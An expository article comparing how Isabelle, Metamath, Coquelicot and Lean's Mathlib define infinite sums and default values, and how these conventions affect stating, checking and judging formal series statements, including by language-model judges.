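Unruh and Eberl's *Theory Infinite_Sum* defines `infsum f A`, the sum of f over a set A, as the limit of the sums over growing finite subsets of A if that limit exists, and as 0 otherwise. Isabelle writes the condition that the limit exists as `f summable_on A`. This is Mathlib's default definition with a set in place of an index type. It needs only two branches, compared with Mathlib's four, because `infsum` requires a Hausdorff codomain, in which limits are unique. The revision history in Isabelle's *Infinite Sum* lists Eberl as the author of the change that introduced this "new notion of infinite sums".

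The laws that hold in Mathlib because the default value is 0 also hold in Isabelle. The rules for negation, reindexing along an injective map, non-negative terms and multiplication by a constant in a division ring need no summability hypothesis. In a general semiring, where the constant may have no inverse, Unruh and Eberl require f to be summable unless the constant is 0. Mathlib's coincidence about constant series also occurs in Isabelle, because Isabelle's `card` also returns 0 for infinite sets.

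Isabelle's `suminf` and `infsum` agree on absolutely convergent real series. On the alternating harmonic series, `suminf` returns log 2 and `infsum` returns 0. On the harmonic series, `infsum` returns 0 and `suminf` returns an unspecified real number, so their equality can be neither proved nor disproved in Isabelle.

### Sets of limits in Metamath

Metamath's main library works in set theory, where the value of an expression can be any set. The expression `G tsums F` takes a family of terms F and a structure G in which to add them. *Theorem tsmsval* (Carneiro, 2015) gives its value as the set of all limits of the finite sums as the finite index sets grow. The members of this set are the X for which Mathlib would write `HasSum F X`, and *tsmsi* (Carneiro, 2015) states that condition in terms of open sets.

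Metamath assigns the empty set to a series without a sum, so its definition needs no default value. If a series has several sums, the set contains all of them. In the earlier example of pairs of real numbers whose distance ignores the second coordinate, the terms (1/2ⁿ, 0) have every pair (2, y) as a sum, and Mathlib has to choose one of these pairs. Carneiro's *tsmsid* (2015) states that a finite sum always belongs to its set, and its description adds that the set may have other members. Mathlib's `tsum` has its finite-support branch for this situation. In a Hausdorff space, the set has at most one element, so it is {X} whenever X belongs to it, as Carneiro's *haustsms2* (2015) states.

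The disadvantage is that a set can't serve as a number in a formula. The rule for negation, Carneiro's *tsmsinv* (2015), therefore has the form "if X is a sum of F, then −X is a sum of −F". Each step of a longer calculation needs such an X and a proof that it belongs to the right set. One way to recover ordinary equations is to take the union of the set, since in set theory the union of {X} is X. Arnoux's *xrge0tsmseq* (2017) does this for sums in the non-negative extended reals, where the set always has exactly one element. For a series without a sum, the union is the empty set, which is again a junk value.

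A statement about a set of sums can also be true only because the set is empty. The harmonic series and 1 + 1 + 1 + … both have an empty set of real sums, so the two sets are equal, and it is vacuously true that every member is at most 1. For convergence in the textbook sense, Metamath has a separate relation between a sequence and its limit.

### Coquelicot and the midpoint

The standard library of Rocq, formerly named Coq, defines convergence as a relation, `Un_cv`, with the usual ε and N. In slides for the fifth Coq Workshop, Lelay showed a limit function in this style. It takes a sequence, along with a number packaged with a proof that the sequence converges to it, and returns the number. Users therefore have to prove that a limit exists before they can write it down. Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond, in *Library Coquelicot.Coquelicot*, describe replacing such functions with total ones, to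 make formulas easier to write.

Coquelicot defines the limit of a sequence as half the sum of its upper and lower limits. The upper limit is the largest value that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and the lower limit is the smallest, with ∞ and −∞ allowed. Both always exist, and they are equal exactly when the sequence has a limit, finite or infinite. `Series` applies this definition to the partial sums and converts the result to a real number, turning ∞ and −∞ into 0. If the upper limit is ∞ and the lower limit is −∞, Coquelicot treats their sum as 0, as with 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose partial sums are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on.

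For Grandi's series, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the upper limit of the partial sums is 1 and the lower limit is 0, so `Series` returns 1/2. Bracketing the terms in pairs gives 0, and leaving the first term out of the brackets gives 1. Assuming the series has a sum S also gives 1/2, because the terms after the first add up to −S, so S = 1 − S.

That calculation is correct in Coquelicot, where the series formed by the terms after the first has the value −1/2. In Mathlib it would give 0 = 1 − 0, which is false, and with Isabelle's `suminf` it gives u = 1 − u, which is undecidable.

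The value 1/2 is also the average that the partial sums approach, a well-known way to assign sums to divergent series. But the midpoint and the average can differ. The series 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + … has partial sums 1, 1, 0, repeating, with average 2/3 and midpoint 1/2. It is the termwise sum of

1 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 + … and 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 + …,

each of which also has midpoint 1/2. Additivity would therefore require 1/2 = 1.

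Multiplying every term of a real series by a constant multiplies its sum by that constant, even if the series diverges. A positive factor multiplies the upper and lower limits, and a negative factor also swaps them. If either limit is infinite, both sides of the equation are 0. MathComp, another collection of Rocq libraries, also writes an infinite sum as a limit of finite sums taken in order, using its own limit function.

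### Three series under six definitions

In the table, ∅ is the empty set and u is Isabelle's unspecified real number. All terms are real numbers.

| Definition | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … | 1 − 1 + 1 − … | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, `∑'` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathlib, `∑'[conditional ℕ]` | log 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Isabelle, `suminf` | log 2 | u | u |
| Isabelle, `infsum` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metamath, `tsums` | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
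| Coquelicot, `Series` | log 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The choice of default affects what follows from a proved equation. In Mathlib, a proof that a real series has a non-zero `∑'` also proves that the series is summable. In Coquelicot, a non-zero sum doesn't prove convergence, since Grandi's series has the value 1/2 but diverges.

In Isabelle, you can't prove that `suminf f = c` implies `f sums c` for any given number c, because u might be c. But suppose you prove, without assumptions, that a particular series has `suminf` equal to 2, and its terms don't depend on u. The proof is valid whatever u is, including u = 3, so the series must converge to 2. A reader can draw this conclusion from the theorem, but an Isabelle user can't apply the argument as a lemma.

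In Lean, the Möbius equation Σ μ(n)/n = 0 has an easy proof, even with the `conditional` filter, because the divergent case holds by definition. This proof doesn't work with `suminf`, where the divergent case would require a proof that the unspecified value u is 0, so one has to prove that the series converges.

It also has the drawback of blocking easy disproofs. Maestro's refutation of Putnam 2017 B3 relied on the value 0. If the problem were stated in Isabelle with the same missing brackets and with `suminf` in place of `∑'`, the theorem would reduce to the claim that u/2 is irrational. Isabelle can neither prove nor refute that, so the faulty problem would look like a hard one that every prover fails to solve.

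A fixed value such as 0 or the midpoint seems better for calculation, because almost all the laws that hold without a hypothesis are lost when the value is unspecified. For statements, `suminf` is safer than `∑'`, but `f sums c`, `HasSum f c` and membership in Metamath's set of sums are safer still, because none of them can be true of a series that has no sum.

### One problem, several claims

Suppose an exercise asks for which real r the geometric series 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r). The textbook answer is −1 < r < 1. With Mathlib's `∑'` or Isabelle's `infsum`, r = 1 is also a solution, because both systems set 1/0 = 0. With Coquelicot's `Series`, r = −1 is also a solution, because both sides are 1/2. With Isabelle's `suminf`, the equation for any r outside the textbook range becomes u = 1/(1 − r), where u is the unspecified value that `suminf` gives every divergent series. At most one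 such r satisfies this equation, but nobody can determine whether one does, so the textbook answer can be neither proved nor disproved.

Similar names make this difference easy to miss. Isabelle's `summable` means convergence in the given order, so applying it to the series with terms (−1)ⁿ n/pₙ states Erdős's question correctly. A person or a language model that ports the statement to Lean word for word will use Mathlib's `Summable`, which differs only in the capital letter, and turn an open problem into a false statement. Isabelle's `summable f` corresponds to `Summable f (conditional ℕ)` in Mathlib, and Mathlib's `Summable f` corresponds to `f summable_on UNIV` in Isabelle, where `UNIV` is the set of all indices.

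## How to state and check a series in Lean

Lean accepts `∑' n, f n` for every f, so an author who wants to claim that a series converges has to write that claim into the statement. Mathlib offers several ways of doing this, and they do not all agree about Leibniz's series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4. Define its terms by

```
noncomputable def leibniz (n : ℕ) : ℝ := (-1)^n / (2 * n + 1)
```

The word `noncomputable` only stops Lean from compiling the definition into a program. In the table, π stands for `Real.pi` and `conditional ℕ` for `SummationFilter.conditional ℕ`.

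| Statement | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `HasSum leibniz (π / 4)` | no | 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … diverges |
| `∑' n, leibniz n = π / 4` | no | the left side is 0 |
| `Summable leibniz ∧ ∑' n, leibniz n = π / 4` | no | both halves are false |
| `Summable leibniz → ∑' n, leibniz n = π / 4` | yes | the assumption is false |
| `Tendsto (fun k ↦ ∑ n ∈ Finset.range k, leibniz n) atTop (𝓝 (π / 4))` | yes | this is the textbook theorem |
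| `HasSum leibniz (π / 4) (conditional ℕ)` | yes | it restates the row above |
| `∑'[conditional ℕ] n, leibniz n = π / 4` | yes | it follows from the row above |

### What each form asserts

`HasSum f c` is the best default for a series that converges absolutely, because this one proposition means both that the sum exists and that it equals c.

For real series, `Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n = c` is equivalent to `HasSum f c`. The first form is longer, but the same pattern works for claims that don't give the sum's exact value, such as `Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n ≤ 1`. One can also write that bound as `∃ a ≤ 1, HasSum f a`.

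Replacing `∧` with `→` would make the statement about Leibniz's series easy to prove, even with 17 in place of π/4, because the series is not `Summable` and the hypothesis is therefore false. A hypothesis `Summable f` is normal in a theorem about all functions f, since many functions satisfy it, but in a theorem about one particular series it removes the claim of convergence. If that series converges only conditionally, the theorem is vacuously true.

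Mathlib's own version of Leibniz's formula, the limit of partial sums mentioned earlier, reads:

```
theorem Real.tendsto_sum_pi_div_four :
    Tendsto (fun k ↦ ∑ i ∈ Finset.range k, (-1 : ℝ)^i / (2 * i + 1))
      atTop (𝓝 (Real.pi / 4))
```

Only finite sums occur here, so a reader who knows what a limit is can check the statement without knowing anything about `tsum`. A classical proof also uses only finite sums. For every k,

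1/(1 + x²) = 1 − x² + x⁴ − … + (−1)^(k−1) x^(2k−2) + (−1)^k x^(2k)/(1 + x²).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives arctan 1 = π/4 on the left, and the first k terms on the right give the k-th partial sum of Leibniz's series. The last term contributes at most the integral of x^(2k), which is 1/(2k + 1). The partial sums therefore tend to π/4.

`HasSum leibniz (π / 4) (conditional ℕ)` is equivalent to the `Tendsto` statement, and it lets later proofs use Mathlib's theorems about sums along a filter. A benchmark fixed to a Mathlib version that predates these filters has to use `Tendsto`. The equation with `∑'[conditional ℕ]` also implies that Leibniz's series converges, because `tsum` would return 0, not π/4, if the series were not summable. If the claimed value is 0, as with the Möbius series, or the claim is an upper bound, the author has to add `Summable f (conditional ℕ)`.

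If the terms are non-negative, the codomain ℝ≥0∞ makes all of this simpler. Every series has a sum there, so `∑' n, f n ≤ 1` is a genuine upper bound, and `∑' n, f n ≠ ∞` states convergence for finite terms. Leibniz's series has negative terms and doesn't fit. Someone who forces it in with `ENNReal.ofReal`, which turns negative numbers into 0, gets 1 + 1/5 + 1/9 + … = ∞. But if we bracket the terms in pairs, each pair is positive, and the following is true:

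```
∑' n : ℕ, (2 : ℝ≥0∞) / ((4 * n + 1) * (4 * n + 3))
  = ENNReal.ofReal (Real.pi / 4)
```

This implies that every second partial sum of the original series tends to π/4, and the other partial sums have the same limit because the terms tend to 0. `ENNReal.toReal`, which converts back to the real numbers, sends ∞ to 0, so a statement about `(∑' n, f n).toReal` has the same weakness as one about a real `∑'`.

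### Brun's theorem

Some theorems assert only that a series converges, without giving its sum. In 1919 Viggo Brun proved this for the reciprocals of the twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the series diverged, there would be infinitely many such pairs, but whether there are is still an open problem.

Lean's *Brun's theorem (convergence of the twin-prime reciprocal sum)*, a page of the problem collection lean-eval, states the theorem as

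```
Summable twinPrimeReciprocalTerm
```

The term at p is 1/p + 1/(p + 2) if p and p + 2 are both prime, and 0 otherwise. All the terms are real and non-negative, so `Summable` correctly translates "converges" here, although it did not for Erdős's question. The statement therefore needs neither a filter nor a `∑'`.

Brun's proof bounds the number of twin prime pairs up to x by a constant times x (log log x)²/(log x)². So there are at most a constant times 2ᵏ (log k)²/k² pairs between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹. Each pair contributes at most 2/2ᵏ, so together they add at most a constant times (log k)²/k², and the sum of these bounds over k is finite. Mathlib had no version of Brun's sieve, the method behind the bound, so a prover presumably had to develop one or find a substitute. Lean's page names five systems that solved the problem between 22 June and 13 July 2026. The first were ByteDance's Seed Prover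 and Harmonic's Aristotle, both on 22 June.

Another translation, that some number equals the `∑'`, would have been trivial to prove, because it holds for any series. The inequality `0 < ∑' p, twinPrimeReciprocalTerm p` is equivalent to Brun's theorem, although it looks trivial because the first non-zero term is 1/3 + 1/5. If the series diverged, its `∑'` would be 0 and the inequality would be false.

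The codomain also matters. If the terms had type ℝ≥0∞, `Summable` would hold automatically and the proof would take one line. Whether the same series is summable in the rational numbers is an open problem. If there are only finitely many twin primes, the rational series is summable because its support is finite. If there are infinitely many, it is summable exactly when its real sum is rational. Disproving summability in the rationals would therefore prove that there are infinitely many twin primes.

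### Checking an existing statement

Most people who need to check a series statement did not write it. They can go through it as follows.

1. Find every `∑'`, including any inside definitions such as `LSeries`, and note its codomain, its filter and the variables it depends on.
2. Try to prove that the function is summable, using only the hypotheses available at that point in the statement.
3. Try to prove that it is not summable, at least for some values of the variables.
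4. Wherever it is not summable, replace the `∑'` by 0 and see whether the statement still has its intended meaning.
5. Try to disprove the whole statement.

Take the series for the arctangent. Textbooks prove it for all x from −1 to 1, endpoints included, and a direct translation is:

```
∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (-1 : ℝ) 1,
  Real.arctan x = ∑' n : ℕ, (-1)^n * x^(2*n + 1) / (2*n + 1)
```

There is one `∑'`, with real terms, the default filter and a variable x. If |x| < 1, the terms are at most |x|^(2n+1) in absolute value, so comparison with a geometric series proves summability. At x = 1 the proof breaks down, because the terms are those of Leibniz's series, and at x = −1 they are the same with opposite signs. Neither series is summable. Replacing the `∑'` by 0 at x = 1 leaves arctan 1 = 0, which is false. Lean can carry out this replacement:

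```
example (h : ¬Summable leibniz) : ∑' n, leibniz n ≠ Real.pi / 4 := by
  rw [tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable h]
  have hpos : 0 < Real.pi / 4 := by positivity
  exact hpos.ne
```

The translation is therefore false, although it fails only at the endpoints, x = 1 and x = −1. One repair is to assume |x| < 1 and write `HasSum`, as Mathlib does in `Real.hasSum_arctan`. Another is to keep the endpoints and sum along `conditional ℕ`. Assuming that the terms are summable at x also gives a provable theorem, but this assumption fails at both endpoints, so the theorem no longer includes Leibniz's formula, and its wording doesn't make the omission obvious.

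If the statement had instead claimed that the `∑'` is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1, it would be true, so no attempt to disprove it could succeed. At x = 1, however, it reduces to 0 ≤ 1, which has nothing to do with the series. Attempting a disproof can expose only false statements, so a checker also needs to replace the sum by 0 to expose those that are true for the wrong reason.

Proving summability can be as hard as proving the theorem. For the reciprocals of the twin primes, summability is the theorem, so a failed attempt to prove it is no evidence that anything is wrong. In a double sum, the inner function must also be proved summable for every value of the outer index. If a prover fails to find a disproof, one may still exist.

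None of the steps reliably catches a wrong starting index either, since shifting the index changes the sum but usually not whether the series is summable. A numerical check is good at finding that kind of mistake, but it doesn't help with the default value. The first thousand terms of Leibniz's series add up to about 0.7851, which agrees with π/4 to three decimal places, so the check would seem to confirm the false `∑'` equation.

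Like the division checker of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a checker for infinite sums could try to prove `Summable` and warn the user when it can't. It would probably raise many false alarms, because summability is often hard to prove and many true statements, such as the scaling rule, don't need it.

### Testing a statement by using it

One can also test a statement by deriving an expected consequence from it. For a claimed sum c, the natural test is to prove in Lean that the statement implies the partial sums tend to c. This works for any `∑'` equation with c ≠ 0, but for the Möbius equation the derivation cannot be completed without a proof of convergence, which is missing.

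*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) applies the idea to theorems in existing Lean projects. A language model writes a theorem from an informal description, the model's version replaces the original, and every later theorem that depends on it is recompiled. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that compiled for 80.3% of the 2,206 problems, but all the dependent theorems compiled for only 38.9%.

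The test would catch the weak Möbius equation if a later proof in the project used it to derive the prime number theorem, but not if the project only used the value of the `∑'`. It can't be applied to a benchmark problem that nothing else depends on. It can also reject good work, because later proofs that rewrite with a `∑'` equation will fail to compile if a model supplies the stronger `HasSum` theorem instead.

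### Language models as judges

AI developers now use language models to do much of this checking. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes a system that splits a hard theorem into an outline of lemmas before proving it, and a language model judges each proposed lemma. The judge's instructions are to look for a `Summable` hypothesis beside each `∑'`. If there is none, the judge should replace a divergent sum with 0 and check whether the lemma becomes false, as it does if the lemma says the sum is at least some positive number. The instructions also include a warning that `Summable` is stronger than conditional convergence. During training, a single invalid lemma gives the whole outline a negative reward. When the system runs, a Lean prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and the system revises the outline if a lemma is disproved.

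This covers most of the procedure above, but the judge checks only whether a lemma is provable. `Summable leibniz → ∑' n, leibniz n = π / 4` would pass because its hypothesis is false. That does little harm inside a larger proof, because the main argument would have to prove `Summable leibniz`, which is impossible. But it would be a serious mistake as the final statement of a benchmark problem.

The judge also receives a list of Lean's conventions, which wrongly gives the logarithm of every non-positive number as 0. In Mathlib, log(−x) = log x, and Aristotle used this convention in its counterexample at x = −1. A judge that followed the list could accept a false lemma or reject a true one. The paper does not report the judge's accuracy, so it is hard to say how well the instructions about infinite sums work.

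In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) examine whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the informal one. Their judge lists the conditions and conclusions of the informal problem and compares each with the Lean version. They instruct it to try values that the author may not have intended, such as 0 and 1, and give it a list of junk values. They warn, for instance, that an improper integral that converges only conditionally gets the value 0 in Lean. The integral of sin x / x over the positive reals is therefore 0 in Lean, although textbooks give π/2. Leibniz's series also converges only conditionally, so its `tsum` is 0 for the same reason.

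Xu and colleagues compared this judge with human annotators. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, it passed only 2.1% of the formalizations that the annotators considered wrong. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, it passed 72.1% of the formalizations they considered wrong. Its overall agreement on ProofNet was still 88.7% because most of the formalizations were right, so a judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss most errors. These figures cover errors of every kind, and the rate for series could be better or worse.

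It may be worse, because the equation `∑' n, leibniz n = π / 4` matches Leibniz's formula symbol by symbol, and the formula appears in many textbooks. A language model that treats `∑'` as the textbook sum will not flag an error. Asking it for an informal proof may not expose the mistake, since it can write out the classical proof, which is correct for the textbook sum. A warning in the instructions should help, but the model still has to apply it to a series it has always seen with the value π/4.

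Asking several judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues also use one judge that compares individual statements and another that looks for missing claims. The second judge missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the first had missed. A disproof in Lean doesn't depend on anyone's reading of `∑'`, because the kernel checks it using the definition.

A warning must also affect whether a revision is kept. In the same study, a model revises its formalization repeatedly, and the system keeps any revision that improves Lean's response, even if a judge objects. The study traces five cases on the two Lean benchmarks in which a revision made a faithful statement unfaithful. The system kept three of these revisions because they brought the code closer to compiling, although a judge had flagged a new problem in two of the three.

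### Classifying the error

A verdict alone does not tell the author what to fix. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name the type of error, locate it and propose a correction. Two of its 28 error categories concern how Lean evaluates formulas. One covers rounding and truncation in types such as the natural numbers, and the other covers operator precedence, which would include the missing brackets in Putnam 2017 B3.

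No category is devoted to the value of a sum that doesn't exist. A missing `Summable` would presumably count as a missing premise, the largest category, with 7,243 of the 52,521 faulty examples. For the arctangent series, that label would lead the author to add the premise, which excludes the endpoints. The correct repair is to change the kind of summation.

On 7,030 test examples, the main model had an F1 score of 0.88 for telling faulty statements from good ones and 0.71 for naming the category. F1 combines the share of flagged statements that are faulty with the share of faulty statements that are flagged. But about three quarters of the examples are faulty, so a program that flagged every example would already score about 0.86 on the first task.

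The faults in the test set are also artificial, because Claude Sonnet 4 inserted them into correct statements. On ConsistencyCheck, where human experts labelled naturally occurring errors in miniF2F and ProofNet, the score fell to 0.60, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.74 without special training. As with the judges, these scores combine all kinds of errors, and there is no separate result for infinite sums.

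### Human review

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians checked 430 formalized exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, and that this checking was more laborious than the translation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could retry after each error message, got at least part of its Lean code to compile for 95.5% of the book's 1,966 exercises. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, rated only 51.2% of the agent's files as faithful. The study did not calibrate these ratings against experts and treats them as a way to compare models.

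For the published collection, one contributor prepares each exercise and a second mathematician reviews it. Before translation into Lean, the contributor rewrites the exercise as a self-contained theorem that includes all the hypotheses the textbook leaves to context. The exercises are about algebra, but this step would suit series well. "Show that the sum is π/4" would become "the partial sums, taken in the given order, tend to π/4", which translates directly into `Tendsto` and leaves no reason to write a plain `∑'`.
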